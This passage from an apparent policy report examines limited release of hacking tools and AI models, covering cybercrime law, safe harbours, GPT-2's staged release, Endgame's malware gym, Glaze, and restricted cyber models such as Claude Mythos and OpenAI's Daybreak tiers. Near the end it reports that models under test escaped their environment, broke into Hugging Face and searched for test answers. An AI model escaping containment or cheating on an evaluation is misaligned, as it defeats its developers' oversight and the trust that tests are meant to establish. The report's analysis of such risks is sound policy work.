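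The next stage matters more to researchers. In December 2025, techUK (2025) publicised a consultation on industry guidelines that invited contributions from vulnerability researchers and exploit developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* explains that the organisers want to define responsible behaviour for individuals as well as companies. Fortra, which makes a vetted tool, has joined the process and will have some say in the result. A university group that publishes attacks on classifiers might not think to take part, although a broad definition of the industry could easily include a company it founds.

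### Criminal law on tools and testing

Export law governs where a hacking tool can go, but criminal law can punish a person for supplying it at all. The Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to prohibit the production or sale of programs designed mainly for hacking offences, if the supplier intends them to be used for such an offence. It explicitly exempts authorised testing.

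Countries differ on when supplying a hacking tool is a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who supplies a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in a hacking offence, even if they don't want it used that way. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Germany passed a similar law in 2007, which alarmed security researchers. In 2009 its constitutional court held that the law didn't cover a dual-use tool merely because a criminal could misuse it.

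The British wording creates an odd risk for authors who write frank impact statements. A researcher who writes that criminals will probably use her attack has recorded something close to the belief the law forbids, which she could have avoided by saying nothing. A prosecution still seems very unlikely. The misuse she expects would have to be a hacking offence, and uploading an altered picture to a website that invites uploads may not be one. The risk is greater for someone who publishes a tool for getting malware past detectors.

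Testing a live system leads to legal trouble more often than publishing does. US federal law makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. This helps a researcher who has an account with an image-labelling service and sends it altered pictures, as Liu and colleagues did with four companies. On that reading, breaking the service's terms of use is probably not a federal crime, though the court left open how far contract terms can determine which parts are closed. The same law forbids deliberately damaging a computer, which includes harming the integrity of its data. A lawyer could argue that corrupting a model's training data does such harm,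 but the argument is much weaker for making the model mislabel a single picture, which leaves the model unchanged.

A researcher who faces no risk of prosecution can still lose her account or be sued for breach of contract. This weakens the main argument for publishing query-saving attacks, which is that outside auditors can use them to test commercial services. If auditors can't use an attack lawfully, or fear that they can't, publishing it loses most of its benefit, while criminals go on using it.

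Safe harbours are promises not to punish people who test in good faith. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, meaning work that aims to find or correct a flaw and avoids harming the public. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't specify whether a classifier's weakness to altered images counts as a security flaw. British security companies have campaigned for a statutory defence.

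*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing itself. The second promise is less common and probably more useful to most researchers. The paper also suggests that universities or another independent body could help decide who qualifies, so that companies can't favour friendly researchers.

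A safe harbour protects conduct, so claiming to be a researcher would not protect a criminal who sold access to a system or never reported what she found. It also gives nobody an attack they didn't already have. It is an easier way than licensing the code to help defenders benefit more from a published attack, although it does nothing to reduce how much criminals benefit.

### What carries over to attack algorithms

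Cobalt Strike's publisher could act against pirates because the program is large, needs constant maintenance and connects to servers. A short algorithm in a machine-learning paper has none of these features.

| Control | Cobalt Strike | Published attack algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a customer | Possible, though pirated copies get round it | Readers of the paper need no permission |
| Updating | Old copies fall behind, and scanners learn to recognise them | The program computes a new alteration for each input |
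| Revoking | A licence can lapse or the supplier can cancel it | There is nothing to cancel |
| Tracing | Analysts can find control servers by scanning the internet | The queries go to the target, so usually only its operator sees them |
| Taking down | Hosts remove servers and unauthorised copies | A rewritten program infringes no copyright |

Hacking tools and adversarial attacks differ especially in how they age. An old copy of Beacon becomes less useful because its code stays the same while detectors improve. An attack that searches each classifier for a weakness adapts to new models automatically. It becomes less useful only if operators change something general, such as how many queries they allow or how they detect suspicious ones.

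The cost of writing a substitute also limits what vetting can achieve. In the cost model from the theory section, an attacker who earns $15 per target after paying for queries needs 134 targets to recover $2,000 spent on building a tool. If a vetted supplier's product costs $4,000 on the black market, as Brute Ratel did, the attacker would need 267 targets to recover the price, and so will build a tool instead. Restricting the product therefore can't raise the attacker's cost of getting a tool above $2,000. A good substitute for a product like Cobalt Strike takes skilled programmers a long time to write, so restricting it could achieve more. But the security company Bishop Fox developed an alternative, Sliver, and released it for free, and Recorded Future notes that most of the twenty offensive tools with the most servers are at least partly open source. Restricting an attack is far less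 likely to work when its pseudocode has been published.

Vetted sale is better suited to tools whose value lies mainly in their upkeep. For example, a company might test malware detectors by producing new evasive files every day and checking each one against the newest products. A stolen copy would soon be out of date, and a rival couldn't reproduce the service from a paper. The history of the two hacking tools suggests that such a company could mark each customer's copy so that leaks can be traced, and check that customers have real clients and premises as well as registration papers. It should also give detector makers a copy from the start, since they apparently learned a good deal from Brute Ratel only after it leaked. Keeping the file generator on the company's own servers would protect it better still, because customers would have no copy to leak.

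## Cases of limited release in machine learning

Since 2019, developers have tried several ways of limiting who can use a model or program. Most of the well-documented cases concern whole models. A model costs far more to rebuild than an adversarial attack, so withholding attack code should delay others for less time than withholding these models did.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only the smallest version. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, describes how the company released the rest over nine months.

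| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI gave research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin access to a larger model before its public release. The groups either received the model under a non-commercial agreement or used a secure interface that returned only text. The agreements took a lot of negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once for access to several models.

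Meanwhile OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no clearly malicious code and only a few explicit plans. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the publicity around withholding the model may have created some of the interest that worried the company.

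These observations are reassuring about beginners but weak evidence about governments or organised criminals, who don't plan on open forums. Hardly anyone could have misused the largest model for most of the nine months, so the forums couldn't show what people would do with it.

The Cornell researchers picked the most readable fake news stories from each version of the model and tested whether readers found them credible. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for each of the two larger models, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that the largest model wrote better than the second largest, but the gap was smaller than that between the second largest and the 355-million-parameter model. The last three months of the delay therefore protected readers from a fairly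 small improvement.

By November OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95% of the time when half the texts were machine-written. The detector would be less useful on a website where machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2 and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 of those and 495 posts by people. OpenAI published the detector's code although it knew the code could also help someone evade detection.

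### Two master's students

In August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced a model with the same number of parameters in *OpenGPT-2* and put its weights online. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. OpenAI hadn't released its training text, so they collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google supplied. On most datasets, the model predicted text about as well as the original.

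The researchers who replicated GPT-2 adapted the code of Grover, another text generator, instead of writing a training program from scratch. So OpenAI's restriction failed partly because a different laboratory had published its code.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2. He intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Brown students were not persuaded, and their publication alone was enough to end the restriction. OpenAI admitted that it had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got.

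Gokaslan and Cohen took their success as proof that many people could replicate GPT-2. But few spammers would have had $50,000 worth of free computing, and spammers can also pay people to write. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to hinder mainly attackers with low or moderate skill, which seems right for the first six months. After the students published their model, attackers no longer needed the skill to train one.

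Replication has since become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 for $20. The largest version still costs more, but anyone who withholds a model has to expect that replicating it will get cheaper every year.

### The arguments against waiting

In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. A month is long enough for a software company to write a patch, but no equivalent fix can protect newspaper readers from generated text. The comparison shows that a delay needs a purpose, but it doesn't show how long the delay must be to achieve it.

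Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for limiting release, arguing that text generators weren't dangerous. Later, when his own team released a text generator called CTRL in full, he accepted that such models were dangerous and argued that defenders therefore needed access to them. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* also gives transparency and reproducibility as reasons. Socher may have changed his mind, but together his two arguments favour release whether or not a model is dangerous, so they can't help anyone decide which models to withhold.

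The fullest case came from Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington whose team built Grover. The team designed it to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. In June 2019 they published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Several months later they made that public too. Zellers gave three reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*:

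- The danger was small for the time being. Grover could pick out its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, and propagandists would still have needed a lot of human labour to keep the text on message.
- The largest model had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one.
- Researchers needed the weights to build defences, since the best detector of Grover's writing was Grover itself after further training.

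OpenAI's detector undermines the third reason. Solaiman and colleagues built it from RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to write text, and it outperformed a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity trained for the same task. Such a detector needs samples of the generator's writing, which OpenAI had published in May without the larger weights. The reason still holds in a weaker form, because attackers can train a generator further on their own material. The Middlebury researchers did this with extremist writings and found that Grover then detected far less of GPT-2's output. They needed the model itself to discover this, because samples from the original would not have been enough.

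Zellers acknowledged that vetting every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules alone, so another group might choose quite different ones. He suggested that authors submit code for a smaller model and let reviewers vote on whether to release the full model.

### Endgame's rules for security research

Endgame, a security company that Elastic later bought, had published attack tools for years. A week after OpenAI's announcement, its researchers explained in Elastic's *Why we release our security research* how they decided what to release. They invited people with no stake in the publication to debate the worst that could happen. They gave affected parties early warning and plenty of time to respond, and they expected public criticism. They also gave other authors the benefit of the doubt, because people who withhold or release a model may have reasons that outsiders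 don't know.

Endgame released a "malware gym", a program that learns by trial and error how to alter a malicious file until a machine-learning detector classifies it as harmless. Endgame published it along with the best defence it knew. The target detector was similar to commercial products but not a copy of any, so no particular vendor had a flaw to fix. Endgame also argued that criminals would need much effort to make the method work and had easier ways to evade a virus scanner. It also released EMBER, a dataset and a ready-made detector, partly so that researchers could practise attacks on the detector.

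The four rules describe how to decide, but not how much danger is too much. Endgame's examples suggest a more useful test: whether a new attack is easier for criminals than what they already do. Phishers' success with blurred logos supports Endgame's judgement about its own tool. But the answer can change after release, since somebody may package a difficult method into an easy tool or an AI model may learn to carry it out.

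Researchers at Endgame saw a case for withholding GPT-2. They wrote that governments could reproduce the model, but that this was no reason to give it to every beginner. They wanted authors to be able to submit a dangerous model for review, and for the reviewers to publish a report that included ways to reduce the harm.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists use adversarial changes to protect their work from image generators. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from a team at the University of Chicago, slightly alter a picture before the artist posts it. The team designed Glaze to stop a generator trained on the picture from learning the artist's style. They designed Nightshade to damage what the generator learns, which gives companies a reason not to use pictures without permission.

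The Glaze team has let people download Glaze since 2023 and Nightshade since 2024, but has kept the source code private. It says that anyone trying to remove the protection could use the code to develop and test a method much faster. This is a real danger because artists can't re-protect copies of a picture that others have already collected.

Critics use the same fact to argue against secrecy. An artist has to decide whether to post her work before she knows if the protection will last, and outsiders can't give her a reliable answer without examining the code. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen published defences, had the code for all of them. Attackers can run the downloaded program as often as they like, and Swire's model predicts that secrecy will help little in that situation. Researchers have reported ways to get around both programs without the source code.

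The team could instead give the code to a few independent testers who agree to publish their verdict immediately and the details later. Artists would then learn of a weakness before it became easy to exploit. This would depend on choosing testers whom both the team and its critics trust.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which would use the model to prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026). About 50 organisations initially took part in the programme, Project Glasswing, and Anthropic committed $100 million in free usage to it. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026).

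Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier release.

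Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. There, repairs fell far behind.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

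Some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094. Several others asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic expected many more repairs because most of the reports were recent. It acknowledged, however, that it was adding to an overloaded system. It did not measure how many attacks the restriction had prevented.

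On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security standards first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually.

The US government then used an export-control order to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the April preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off. Vetted defenders can evidently lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

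According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Mythos 5 was available again by 21 August, this time through a product for checking code. The company also added a $35 million fund for open-source security, provided as Claude usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits cover finding flaws and drafting patches, but not paying volunteers to review them.

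In October, Anthropic opened a three-level access programme to qualifying security professionals and moved the original partners into one of the levels, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's main page. TrustList's software directory listing, *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the 9 November version as the same model as Fable 5.2 without the safeguards on hacking and biology. Customers who don't qualify for Mythos can use Fable. At the end of the month, verified US public-sector security teams got Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

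In eight months, the restriction changed from keeping a whole model secret to restricting access to only its most dangerous functions. Ordinary users lose far less under the newer restriction, but it works only while the safeguards on the public version hold.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began by restricting access to cybersecurity versions of its models. Its programme, Daybreak, started in June 2026 and split in August into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for authorised attack work such as writing exploits. Applicants for either tier must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models, according to Shivam in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*.

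OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out high-risk requests, such as getting round a login check or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, a defender who passes the Blue checks gains almost nothing over the general public. Blue is still useful for tasks such as reviewing code, which the test didn't cover. But someone who needs to show that a flaw is exploitable must have access to Red.

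OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the company slowed Astra's development in August because it couldn't rule out that the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it gave only a small group access to the model's full hacking functions.

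In November OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated above Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra didn't refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites two reports on how the company had used the model. CyberScoop reported at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and exploits for 948 in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and wrote that the owners had patched everything. TechCrunch, however, described the 948 as potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches, which protect nobody until people install them.

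TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue. A large criminal group could afford that, which is a reason to restrict the model for now.

Vetting customers doesn't protect against the developer's own accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both with fewer refusals than usual. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Engadget reports that OpenAI took days to notice. No customer was involved, so even a model that only its developer can use needs secure containment.

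### How much time a restriction buys

According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. This is the shortest delay among the cases recorded here. Other groups took about six months to match the largest version of GPT-2.

When Anthropic lifts its restriction on Mythos Preview matters less than when someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class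 within 6 to 12 months.

| Basis of the estimate | When an equivalent would appear |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lag, from 7 April | Early August 2026 |
| AI Security Institute's lag, from 7 April | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's forecast of 2 June | December 2026 to June 2027 |

These dates are rough. The measured lags are for models that were already in use, and an unusually large advance might take longer to copy. Anthropic's forecast also includes companies that may keep their own models closed. Still, all three suggest a delay of months, and defenders may need longer. Anthropic expected the open-source scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws if reviewers kept confirming its findings at the rate they had by May. The 75 patches amount to at most 12 a week since the launch, and at that pace fixing all the flaws would take more than six years. To finish within seven months,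 maintainers would have to patch about 130 a week.

Withholding attack code delays others for less time than withholding a model because the code is easier to rebuild, and AI agents are shortening the work. In PaperBench, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025, agents tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent scored 21%, but agents have improved a great deal since. ExploitGym, a newer test, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Shivam reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on this test than the two OpenAI models the company compared it with.

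A team that withholds code hopes to make it difficult to turn a described weakness into a working program. The best agents for this work are restricted, so an attacker may have to use an open model that is some months behind. But an attack on an image classifier is usually a much shorter program than the code for a whole paper's experiments. An author who publishes full pseudocode and withholds only the code will probably delay anyone with a good agent by days or weeks. In the model from the theory section, such a short delay does little good or harm.

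Withholding part of a work is more effective when that part is expensive to reproduce. Gokaslan and Cohen had a description of GPT-2 and suitable code, but they still needed $50,000 of computing to replicate the model. Few adversarial attacks need nearly as much computing.

### When somebody can fix the weakness

The restriction on Mythos Preview has a clear purpose because people can repair the flaws the model reveals. Anthropic follows the usual software security practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after finding it, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes first. For example, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and produced an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Anthropic named the flaw once there was a patch but withheld the full technical analysis for some weeks longer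 to give users time to update.

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. But the weakness in this case was that people believe what they read, which no vendor could fix. Endgame's researchers wrote that people can learn to be suspicious of generated text and pictures, but that there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet. A delay may still have helped platforms prepare, for example by tracking how fast an account posts, but nobody could have said when the danger would be over.

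An operator with early warning of an adversarial attack on a classifier can reduce the weakness but not remove it. A team should therefore agree with operators on specific measures, such as tighter query limits, and end the delay once they are in place. A short wait is enough when the only people to notify are the inventors of a defence, as in the work of Tramèr and colleagues.

Even when a flaw can be patched, coordinated disclosure depends on someone having time to write the patch. In May, Anthropic had a list of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Such a list would be very valuable to anyone who stole it, and it grows whenever a model finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

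### Who pays for the restriction

Limited release first makes results harder to reproduce. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to get details of the GPT-2 evaluation from OpenAI, without success, and couldn't tell whether they had filtered their training text in the same way as OpenAI. Endgame's researchers, who sympathised with OpenAI, pointed out that it is easy to train a model a little too closely on its test material or to show only its best results, both of which open release exposes.

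The developer also supplies most of the evidence about a restricted model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* repeats OpenAI's completion rates but notes that TechRadar couldn't verify them. There is some outside evidence for Mythos Preview, but only because Anthropic let outsiders test it. The AI Security Institute, for instance, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistage attacks.

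Relying on a developer for access can affect what testers publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets it. A board would also make it harder for a developer to favour its friends. But its members would need technical knowledge to judge applicants, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers or their partners.

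TechCrunch reported that some security researchers outside the chosen group feel worse off under Daybreak Blue than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. An attacker with a six-month-old model may well have a better tool than a defender whose model refuses 98% of the relevant requests. The harm falls mainly on independent researchers and small firms, because large security companies are more likely to get into the higher tier. Those companies can then sell protection that their excluded rivals can't match. Solaiman and colleagues warned about such conflicts of interest in 2019.

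Admitting more people reduces these drawbacks but adds risk. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider gain access. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. If the model can be downloaded, a single failure could be permanent. Mythos Preview's partners use it through cloud services, so someone who steals an account can use the model only until somebody notices. A developer that hosts its model can therefore accept the risk of admitting far more people.

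Attack researchers could offer the same kind of access cheaply. If a classifier's operator had agreed to a test, the tester could send the classifier's address to a server. The server would run the attack and return a measure of the classifier's robustness. But it would have to check for consent each time, and a small company might not want a stranger's program to attack its system. The research group would also have to keep the server running for years after publication, which few grants pay for.
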